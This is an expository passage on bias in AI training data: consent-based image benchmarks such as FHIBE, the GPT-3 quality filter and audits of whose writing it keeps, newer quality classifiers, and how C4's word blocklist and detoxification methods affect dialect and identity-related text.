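Illinois residents sued IBM and four other companies in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement, while courts dismissed those against Microsoft and Amazon. Both companies had downloaded the dataset to see whether it would make their products' data more diverse, but neither went on to use it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). Google won a dismissal in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint, and the parties announced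 a settlement on undisclosed terms in October 2025.

### Asking and paying people

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), built by Sony's AI research division, attempts to do the same kind of work with consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 adults, taken in 81 countries and areas. Data vendors recruited the participants online and paid them a median of 12 times the applicable minimum wage. Participants signed a form covering the use of their biometric data, and they can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then deletes their images, tells users to delete the old version, and tries to find replacements, but this cannot undo what other companies have already built with the data.

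Participants stated their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Xiang and colleagues argue that guessing these traits from a picture can entrench stereotypes and harm people when the guess is wrong. They asked about ancestry instead of race because racial categories differ between countries. Participants chose from a preset list of world regions, which is in the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. They could write a different answer to some questions, but the published data records it only as "Not Listed". Participants had less control than the disability organisations that decided the structure of their own image sets.

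Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept little more than a third of them, so each released image cost about $30, compared with $1.08 for each of GeoDE's photographs of objects. Sony spent around $450,000 more on checking, legal services and a data platform, and neither total includes the work of 25 staff. At $30 an image, a dataset as large as FairFace would cost more than $3 million before such fixed costs.

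High pay may also have attracted fraud. Vendors offered more for participants who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit strangers' photographs. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely to show older or lighter-skinned people. It then searched online by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 participants and removed 14 whose pictures it found. At the same rate, there would be about 57 more doubtful cases among the participants it did not check, although a person may legitimately submit a photograph that is also online.

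Sony aimed to spread FHIBE evenly across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but did not succeed. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) acknowledge in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that older people and lighter skin tones are under-represented. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe 4.4%, while low-income countries supplied only 0.3%. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China, California, Texas, Washington and Illinois could not take part.

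### What the portraits revealed

Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies. Groups that combined older age, darker skin and African ancestry were more often among those with the worst results, but the pattern varied by model. One face detector did best on a group of people with she/her pronouns and African ancestry, and another did worst on a group with he/him pronouns and African ancestry.

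Detailed labels let Xiang and colleagues look for causes of differences in accuracy other than group membership. Three models that decide whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for women, which they traced to women's more varied hairstyles. They suggest making such models less sensitive to changes in hair instead of collecting more photographs of women. Detection of whole people was more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, an earlier test set for measuring bias. For one model, the difference by skin tone on FHIBE was no longer statistically significant when they compared only images in which most of the body was visible.

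They also found representational bias. CLIP was more likely to associate people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, sometimes answered "drug dealer" or "thief" when asked for a person's occupation. These answers followed stereotypes of ancestry and gender.

These findings concern existing models, and FHIBE has not been shown to improve one. Its terms forbid training on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. They also forbid inferring a participant's gender or race. Read literally, that rule would prevent anyone from repeating the Gender Shades audit with these photographs. Many models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, probably because its subjects tend to stand in full view near the centre of the picture. FHIBE may therefore understate the errors that people encounter in ordinary use.

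### Equal counts and learned associations

Even a perfectly balanced dataset may teach a model to associate women with kitchens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using two collections of everyday scenes, COCO, labelled for objects, and imSitu, labelled for actions. Some of their models predicted the sex of the person in the picture as well as these labels. The results below come from models that predicted only the labels. Wang and colleagues measured how much those predictions revealed about the person's sex.

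Their measure is called leakage. A second model, the attacker, sees only the correct labels for an image, such as "plate" and "fork", and guesses whether the person is a man or a woman. Its accuracy is the dataset leakage, and 50% means that the labels reveal nothing. Another attacker guesses from the trained model's predictions, which gives the model leakage. Because predictions contain errors, Wang and colleagues also corrupted the correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model. The comparison gives:

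bias amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy

They then discarded images until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. The table shows leakage in per cent and amplification in percentage points.

| Training data | Dataset leakage | Leakage at the model's accuracy | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
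| COCO, balanced | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing almost removed the link between labels and sex from the data, and sex became harder to infer from the model's predictions. But amplification, the leakage the model added beyond what was in the data, did not fall. It rose slightly, which is weak evidence that balancing increases it, especially for COCO, where the rise is smaller than the stated uncertainty of the leakage estimates. Balancing also cut COCO from 22,826 training images to 6,156, which made the model less accurate. The attackers were given the model's detailed numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels, so some of the measured amplification may come from the extra detail in the scores.

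Wang and colleagues think the cause is content that nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women in general, it will predict cooking too often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so its curators could not balance everything else. Developers who rebalance image-caption pairs face the same difficulty.

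Wang and colleagues got better results by changing the training method. They added a network that predicted sex from the model's internal features, and they penalised the model whenever the prediction was correct. This cut amplification on the original COCO data from 9.9 to 4.6 points and on imSitu from 20.5 to 6.6, with a small loss of accuracy. Combining this method with balanced data cut amplification on COCO to 2.5 points, but accuracy was much lower.

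Later work on FHIBE found a cue of this kind in CLIP, which often got the gender wrong for people whose hair did not match the stereotype, such as men with long hair. Including equal numbers of men and women in a dataset would not remove that cue if most of the men had short hair.

### Trade-offs that curators describe

In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people, mostly from North America and Europe, who had built datasets meant to be fair. Several had tried to keep misleading cues out of their data. Citing later research, Zhao and colleagues say that cues linked to demographic groups are ubiquitous and that removing them all is virtually impossible. Sony funded the study and four of its authors also worked on FHIBE, so the study is not an independent judgement of Sony's approach.

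Many curators had to choose between a large dataset and one they could control. Billions of images are too many to inspect, but one curator doubted that people would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Some therefore made small test sets, which can reveal a gap between groups but do not supply the data to close it.

Curators wanted fine-grained categories but often lacked the examples or time to support them. FairFace, for example, dropped its smallest groups. Adding variety in one respect could also reduce it in another. One curator, speaking of race, geography and time of day, said, "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away." Another questioned whether equal numbers were the right target, since groups differ in size in the world where a model will be used.

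Working through vendors made it easier to reach people in many countries but harder to check how they were treated. One curator could not obtain exact pay figures because the vendor kept them confidential. Even Sony relied on vendors to report their minimum pay rates, which it compared with published wage data.

Some curators stored only links to images to avoid violating copyright. As links break, the dataset shrinks and can become unbalanced unless someone replaces the lost images with matching ones.

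## The GPT-3 text filter and the writers it favoured

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a large language model, mainly on web pages from Common Crawl. Much of the web consists of repeated boilerplate, computer code and pornography, and no team of curators could read it all, so OpenAI trained a small program to find pages similar to those in a few collections that people already respected.

### How the filter scored a page

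*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes the filter in an appendix. The filter was a classifier trained to distinguish reference text from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The reference text came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, an earlier OpenAI collection of pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote on one another's posts. Training gave positive weights to words typical of the reference text and negative weights to words typical of the crawl. The classifier scored each new page by adding up the weights of the page's words and converting the sum into a number between 0 and 1, without anyone defining quality or judging pages individually.

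OpenAI did not discard every page below a fixed score. It compared each page's score with a random number, in a way that amounts to this rule:

probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−9)

The filter always kept a page that scored 1. A page's chance of being kept was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. OpenAI set the exponent in this rule to 9 to match the distribution of scores in WebText, so pages that Reddit users had approved helped to set both the standard and how strictly the filter applied it.

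*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that filtering and removing duplicates reduced GPT-3's Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. These pages made up 60% of the training data. The rest was an enlarged WebText, books and Wikipedia, the same kinds of text that OpenAI had used as examples for the filter.

### Editors and voters

Communities chose the contents of two of the three model collections. Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide which subjects deserve an article and which wording stays. A page entered WebText if a Reddit post linking to it had received at least three upvotes. Neither group knew that it was setting a standard for language models, and the Reddit voters were only marking links as worth a look. Nobody consulted the writers of the other pages, so the resulting dataset was not participatory.

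Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, collected what was known about these selectors. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% were liberal, compared with 19% who were conservative. OpenAI never released WebText, but in OpenWebText, an open imitation, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian supplying the most. On Wikipedia, a small number of editors write most of the text, men outnumber women, and few editors live in rural areas. Of the ten people mentioned most on English Wikipedia, seven are US presidents and one, Queen Victoria, is a woman.

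The books are harder to describe because OpenAI did not identify them. Books3, a comparable collection, seems to come from a file-sharing archive of copyrighted e-books, and its most common authors are British and American writers of romance, mysteries and children's books.

### 910,000 articles from school newspapers

The fact that the selectors were a skewed group does not prove that the filter treats writers unequally, and web pages rarely give enough information about their authors to check. Gururangan and colleagues used US high school newspapers because these can be matched to a place. They downloaded articles from schools that used the same website template, kept those from 2010 to 2019, and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state.

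They also had to rebuild the filter from OpenAI's description. They trained their version on 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3, and 240 million words from Common Crawl. It correctly classified 91.7% of texts outside its training data.

The rebuilt filter gave school articles lower scores than professional news. Among 10,000 student opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

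Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores for each newspaper and compared them with census and school records. For the 968 schools with usable records, they used regression to estimate how much the score changes with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. The table applies the main coefficients to two invented schools.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Urban school | Rural school | Urban school's advantage |
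|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | 0% | 100% | 6.9 points |
| Adults with a degree | 0.059 | 60% | 15% | 2.7 points |
| Median home value | 0.010 per doubling | $800,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 points |
| Number of pupils | 0.006 per doubling | 2,000 | 250 | 1.8 points |

The total is about 14 points. If both are public schools with 16 pupils per teacher, the regression predicts average scores of about 0.36 and 0.22. Under OpenAI's rule, a page that scored 0.36 had a 1.2% chance of staying in the training data, and a page that scored 0.22 had a 0.6% chance. A moderate difference in score can therefore halve a page's chances. This is only a rough guide to whole newspapers, because the chance of being kept rises so steeply with score that most of the articles kept from any school would be its few highest-scoring ones.

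### How firm the link to wealth is

All the characteristics together account for only 14% of the variation in scores between schools (R-squared = 0.14). The individual effects are also modest, since home values must double to raise the average score by one point.

The evidence for home value is also the weakest of the four. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school, home value was no longer statistically significant, while rural share, education and school size still were. The shares of Black and Hispanic pupils had no significant effect. When they added the 2016 Republican vote instead, both home value and rural share lost significance. These characteristics are too closely correlated for the data to separate their effects cleanly.

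The school regression does not control for the articles' topic or length. Pupils at large city schools may write longer articles and more about national politics, and the filter scores such articles highly whoever writes them. In that case, the filter would still reduce the share of rural writing in a training dataset, but it would be favouring certain subjects more than a way of using English.

The sample covers one genre in one country, and it leaves out schools without a website and schools in areas where the typical home is worth $1 million or more. The study used a replica of the GPT-3 filter. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model on the articles that passed, partly because the students who wrote them were minors, so the study measures who gets through the filter but not any performance gap that follows.

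### Reliable news, good essays and prize-winning books

One possible defence of the filter is that it selects good writing, and that well-funded schools produce more of it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by comparing the filter's results with three other standards of quality.

They scored about 9,900 articles from news sources that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the correlation with the examiners' grades was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Answers to one question about advertising scored about 67 points higher than answers to the baseline question. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower even than amateur fan fiction.

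OpenAI never intended the filter to check facts or judge poems, and a classifier that counts words could hardly do either. The tests still undermine the name "quality filter". The standards used for comparison are also biased. A 2016 count found that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes had gone to white authors and 84% to men.

Gururangan and colleagues say the filter reflects a language ideology, a term from sociolinguistics for the often unspoken beliefs people use to justify treating some ways of using language as better than others. They argue that no one can build a text collection without adopting such an ideology, so curators should state theirs and choose it to suit the model's purpose. On this view, no collection of text is general-purpose. That is hard to reconcile with how companies sell language models, but it follows fairly directly from the results, because a filter suited to encyclopedic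 answers is a poor way to choose text for a model that will help people write plays.

### Newer filters and their model texts

Developers still use classifiers of this kind, but many now train them on texts that resemble a chatbot's answers instead of encyclopedia articles and books. The filter in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) learned from 200,000 positive examples. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers produced mostly by the language model GPT-4. The other half paired questions with their highest-voted answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Reddit votes thus still help determine which texts serve as positive examples, but the votes are now for explanations instead of links. The filter in *Olmo 3* uses both sources and adds two collections of chatbot conversations.

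FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset, selects pages for their educational value rather than their resemblance to a set of reference texts. *SmolLM2* (2025) explains that the dataset's makers prompted the language model Llama 3 to rate sample pages from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings. Pages usually need a score of at least 3 to be included. The criterion is explicit, unlike GPT-3's, but Llama 3 itself learned from filtered web text.

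*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu's selection method draws heavily on sites such as Britannica and the science news service phys.org, while DCLM's draws heavily on question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit.

### What the newer filters select for

Much of what these classifiers score as quality is topic and format. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They copied FineWeb-Edu's mixture of topics and formats without using its scores to choose individual pages, and this alone achieved up to 84% of the filter's improvement on standard tests. Copying DCLM's mixture worked much less well, so DCLM's filter must respond to something finer than topic and format.

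A page's style can also affect its rating. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average rating rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and ratings from two similar classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. Some pages may have become clearer, so the whole rise is not necessarily an error. But the language-model ratings used to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier also look generous. Student annotators following the same instructions scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower. Those pages were chosen because their scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

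It would be natural to conclude that a filter fills the training data with text like its models. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show why this is not quite right. An ideal classifier gives a page the score

score = h / (h + w)

where h is how common that kind of page is among the model texts and w is how common it is in the web crawl. Suppose that personal advice makes up 10% of the model texts and 20% of the crawl. It scores 10/30, or 0.33. Literary criticism, at 2% of the model texts and 1% of the crawl, scores 0.67, although it is five times rarer among the texts that the filter is supposed to imitate. A kind of writing can lose its place just by being very common on the web.

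Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed the effect by training language models with 350 million parameters. As they kept a smaller and higher-scoring share of the crawl, the models generally answered more school science questions correctly. But for most sets of model texts, strict filtering eventually made the language models worse at predicting the model texts themselves. The filters helped mainly by removing noise, but they don't reliably remove offensive text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters left most toxic passages in place, which is one reason developers also use word blocklists.

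### Later audits of whose writing gets through

In *AboutMe*, the closest successor to the newspaper study, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from those pages. They ran ten filters, including the replica of GPT-3's, on another page from each site.

When researchers used a replica of the GPT-3 filter to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents about 24%. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, news correspondents kept 38% of their pages and game developers 37%. Several filters gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was weak. A page's topic generally affected filtering more than its location or whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation.

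Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to score higher than individuals because they have editors to polish their text, but nearly every filter favoured individuals. They also found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its pages' scores. This counts against a simple rule that filters favour the rich, but it does not contradict the newspaper study, which compared places within one country. Pages from Asia often scored low, particularly on the filters that check whether a page is in English, because many mix English with another language.

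Neither audit examined dialect directly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on texts in African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak, and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so using an encyclopedia as the standard does not always make a filter more likely to remove these texts.

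Deas and colleagues also measured how much African American Language each of 12 large datasets contains. They detected it in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a filtered subset of FineWeb, or roughly a thirtieth as much. This is the most direct evidence of what a newer filter does to a group's writing, but the program that detected the dialect was unreliable. When annotators who speak the dialect checked texts the program had flagged in another dataset, they found its features in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which any sensible filter would remove.

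No one appears to have repeated the newspaper study with the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM filters, so it is unknown whether their scores also rise with the education and home values of an author's neighbourhood. Ziems and colleagues still cite the 2022 study in their 2026 survey for the point that developers' values shape quality filters.

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated pages from 100 languages into English, scored them with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and trained classifiers to predict those scores from the original text. They looked for cultural bias by testing models trained on the filtered pages with questions about different countries. The adapted FineWeb-Edu filter did as well as one trained on native examples (61.6% against 61.4%), while a version trained only on English scores did slightly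 worse, at 59.3%. These tests measure whether a model knows facts about Brazil or Japan, but they cannot show which Brazilians or Japanese wrote the pages that the filter kept. They also don't test the English classifier's own standard of quality.

### The case for filtering

Developers filter training text because it raises models' scores on the tests they use. Wettig and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text and averaged their accuracy over nine tests. The average was 51.6% without a quality filter, 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and 55.1% with the DCLM filter. Filtering also helps in other languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) raised average accuracy from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese and from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish, though they could not tell whether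 their classifier had learned to detect sound content or just tidy formatting. Filtering also saves money, since a filtered dataset can match an unfiltered one with as little as a tenth of the text.

A group whose writing the filter removes may still benefit if the resulting model answers the group's questions more accurately, and the audits do not refute this. But the gains depend on the kind of question tested. In Wettig and colleagues' results, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on easy science questions from 62.2% to 71.9% and lowered it on questions about everyday social situations from 49.9% to 47.9%. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests are unlikely to include African American Language, so a developer who chooses filters by test score has no incentive to keep text written in it.

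The preference for certain subjects can be reduced without giving up filtering. *Olmo 3* sorted pages into 24 topics and then ranked them by quality within each topic, so a page about fashion is compared with other pages about fashion and not with physics lectures. The amount of each topic to include could then be set separately. Within a topic, the ranking still depends on how closely a page resembles answers written by chatbots or upvoted on Reddit.

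## Word lists that remove offensive text

Many developers run a separate filter to remove hateful or sexual text, because a language model trained on less abuse should produce less of it. But people who suffer abuse also write about it, and some have adopted the insulting words to describe themselves. A word-based filter can remove their writing as well as the abuse.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides filters for offensive text into three types, which check a page's web address, look for forbidden words, or rely on a classifier's score. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter of the first type, which combines a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address. Blocking addresses removes pornographic sites with little computation but misses abuse on ordinary sites. Word lists catch some of that abuse, but they also remove pages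 that merely discuss a slur.

### One word discards a page

The best-documented word list is the one behind the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), the English web text on which Google trained its T5 language model. The makers of C4 started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an audit of C4 from 2021, gives their main rules:

1. Drop every line that has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop.
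2. Discard every page that has fewer than five sentences or contains "lorem ipsum" placeholder text.
3. Discard every page that contains any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".
4. Discard every page that a language detector is less than 99% sure is in English.

The third rule discards any page that contains a word on the list, regardless of what the word means there or how often it occurs. The list was written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a missing word does little harm. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs for gay and Black people, so a single mention of "sex" is enough to discard a long article about contraception.

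The word list cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A single match is enough to remove a page, so long pages are more likely to be removed. If a listed word turned up at random once in 10,000 words, a 400-word page would have a 4% chance of containing one, and a 4,000-word page a 33% chance.

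Google derived T5's vocabulary from text filtered with the list, so the vocabulary has no token for "sex". The tokenizer instead splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### What C4 lost

The auditors sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, contained largely sexual content. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

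They then searched for 22 patterns of words that name identities, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "European", and calculated a score for each:

score = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

P is the share of pages. A score above zero means that mention and removal coincide more often than they would by chance. Words for sexual orientations scored highest, above words for race and ethnicity. The audit charts these scores but does not convert them into removal rates.

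Many, though not most, of the removed pages were harmless. In a random sample of 50, the auditors judged 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these harmless pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the sample was so small, either figure could be off by ten percentage points or more.

To study dialect, the auditors used a model trained on 60 million tweets linked to the census profiles of the places they came from. The list removed 42% of the pages that this model classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Some of the difference may be circular, because the list contains a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves, and a dialect model trained on tweets may treat the same word as a sign of African American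 English. The dialect detector in Deas and colleagues' study was unreliable, which is another reason for caution.

The list is also not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect made up 0.07% of pages after filtering. If the list removed 42% of the pages in that dialect, the dialect's share before filtering was still only about 0.11%.

The audit recommends against using blocklists to filter web text. It predicts that models trained on C4 will perform poorly on text by and about the people whose pages the blocklist removed, but it does not test this by training a model.

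### The 2026 audit of four filters

Few developers now release enough information for anyone to repeat such an audit. *What Are They Filtering Out?* surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent reports usually describe filtering in general terms and leave out the code. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering harmful text. Auditors therefore have to run the published filters on fresh web text.

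In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four filters on sentences that mention a gender or a part of the world, taken from 102,727 English web documents. Two of the filters were word lists, C4's list and Hatebase, which contains mainly racist and misogynist slurs. The other two were classifiers. One was used to build Dolma, an open training dataset, and the other, HateBERT, was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. The table shows how often each filter flagged these sentences, by the group mentioned.

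| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Of these four filters, only the C4 list shows a large difference by gender, and Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues still conclude that filters systematically erase marginalised groups.

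Even the result for the C4 list is weaker than it looks, because the rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people, and the C4 list flags 300 in each group. The other filters flag a further 90 transgender sentences and 320 cisgender ones. Among the flagged sentences, the list's rate is 300/390, or 77%, for transgender mentions and 300/620, or 48%, for cisgender ones. These rates nearly match the published figures, even though the list in this example flags both groups equally often. The real list may well remove transgender mentions more often, but the audit does not show that it does.

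The published rates also don't fit the description of the set. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four rates in each column should add up to at least 100%, but the cisgender and male columns add up to about 77%.

*What Are They Filtering Out?*, which shares two authors with the 2026 audit, provides the missing comparison with ordinary text, though not for transgender people. It counted all mentions of named people in five samples of web pages. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The list therefore removed a small share of mentions in every group, but the share was larger for women than for men, and larger for Westerners than for the other group.

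Pornography accounts for some of the difference between women and men, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. The list's most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a man's name. Both studies count sentences, but C4's rule discards the whole page, so the loss of text would be larger.

The 99.3% for Central America may come from a few odd sources, such as the same advertisements or spam pages appearing many times. It is hard to explain otherwise why nearly every flagged sentence about the region would contain a word from a mainly sexual list. Stranisci and colleagues do not break the figure down by website, and their margins of error treat each sentence as independent, so repeated text would make the figure look more certain than it is.

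### Two students and 500 sentences

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged, including one that described a drag queen in a story and another, flagged by the Dolma classifier, that explained how doctors examine warts.

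The researchers chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so 88.5% does not estimate how much of all flagged text is worth keeping. Text that every filter flags is probably less often worth keeping. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because they wanted to keep most of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

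They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities. One was an advertisement for webcam performers that all four filters had passed. They marked 22 others, including an escort advertisement, to be kept so that sex workers would remain visible. These decisions are hard, and a more precise filter would not settle which judgement to follow.

### What removal achieves

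The argument for removing offensive text is that models trained without it produce less of it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a version of C4 made without the word list, and on filtered versions of it. Some were filtered with the word list and others with Perspective, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to find it toxic. The table shows the average percentage change from the unfiltered model.

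| Pages removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing a listed word | 78.6% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |
| Perspective score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| The least toxic pages | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

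The word list reduced toxic output by about a quarter. The reduction was largest on prompts about gender, race and religion, where the toxicity score fell from 3.9 to 2.3. This is evidence that removing text can lessen representational bias, at least in its crudest form.

A classifier achieved nearly as much while discarding 14% of the data instead of 21%. However, Perspective also scored the models' output, which gives filters based on it an advantage over the word list.

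Filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic text, a skill that websites need for moderation, and slightly worse at answering ordinary questions. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of data may explain the second effect, but models trained on quality-filtered text answered questions better even though the filter removed more than half the data.

These averages don't show who is harmed. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of reducing toxicity and found that they made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. Automatic scoring also exaggerated the toxicity that remained, since human raters often disagreed with the classifier's high toxicity scores after strong measures to reduce toxicity.

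*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) describes a way to separate dialect from content. The researchers measured how well detoxified models predicted harmless tweets in white-aligned English and equivalent messages in African American English. Every detoxification technique made the models somewhat worse even on the white-aligned tweets. Stranisci and colleagues cite the study as evidence that filtering by identity terms can make a model work less well for the people those terms describe.

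### Learning what abuse looks like

Removing toxic text from pretraining data may make a finished chatbot more toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on a constant amount of clean text from C4 and increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried to reduce the models' toxicity and measured it on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, where lower scores are better.

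| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means finding the pattern in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity, then shifting the numbers away from it while the model writes. Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic without steering, but less toxic with it. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity through the same internal numbers as unrelated concepts, so it is hard to suppress toxicity without disturbing those concepts. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal numbers of a model trained with 4chan text.

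The benefit from steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. The models tested were also small. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right share of 4chan data by experiment. Their result is an argument against removing all abuse, but it provides little evidence about the harmless pages that a word list discards, because 4chan contains few of those.

### Labels from the people insulted

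Someone has to label the examples that a classifier learns from before it can replace a word list. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked members of the group discussed in each example to label it. They took 2,520 posts from ToxiGen about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. A language model then wrote friendly and hostile comments to go before and after each post, and these added versions brought the dataset to 6,822 items.

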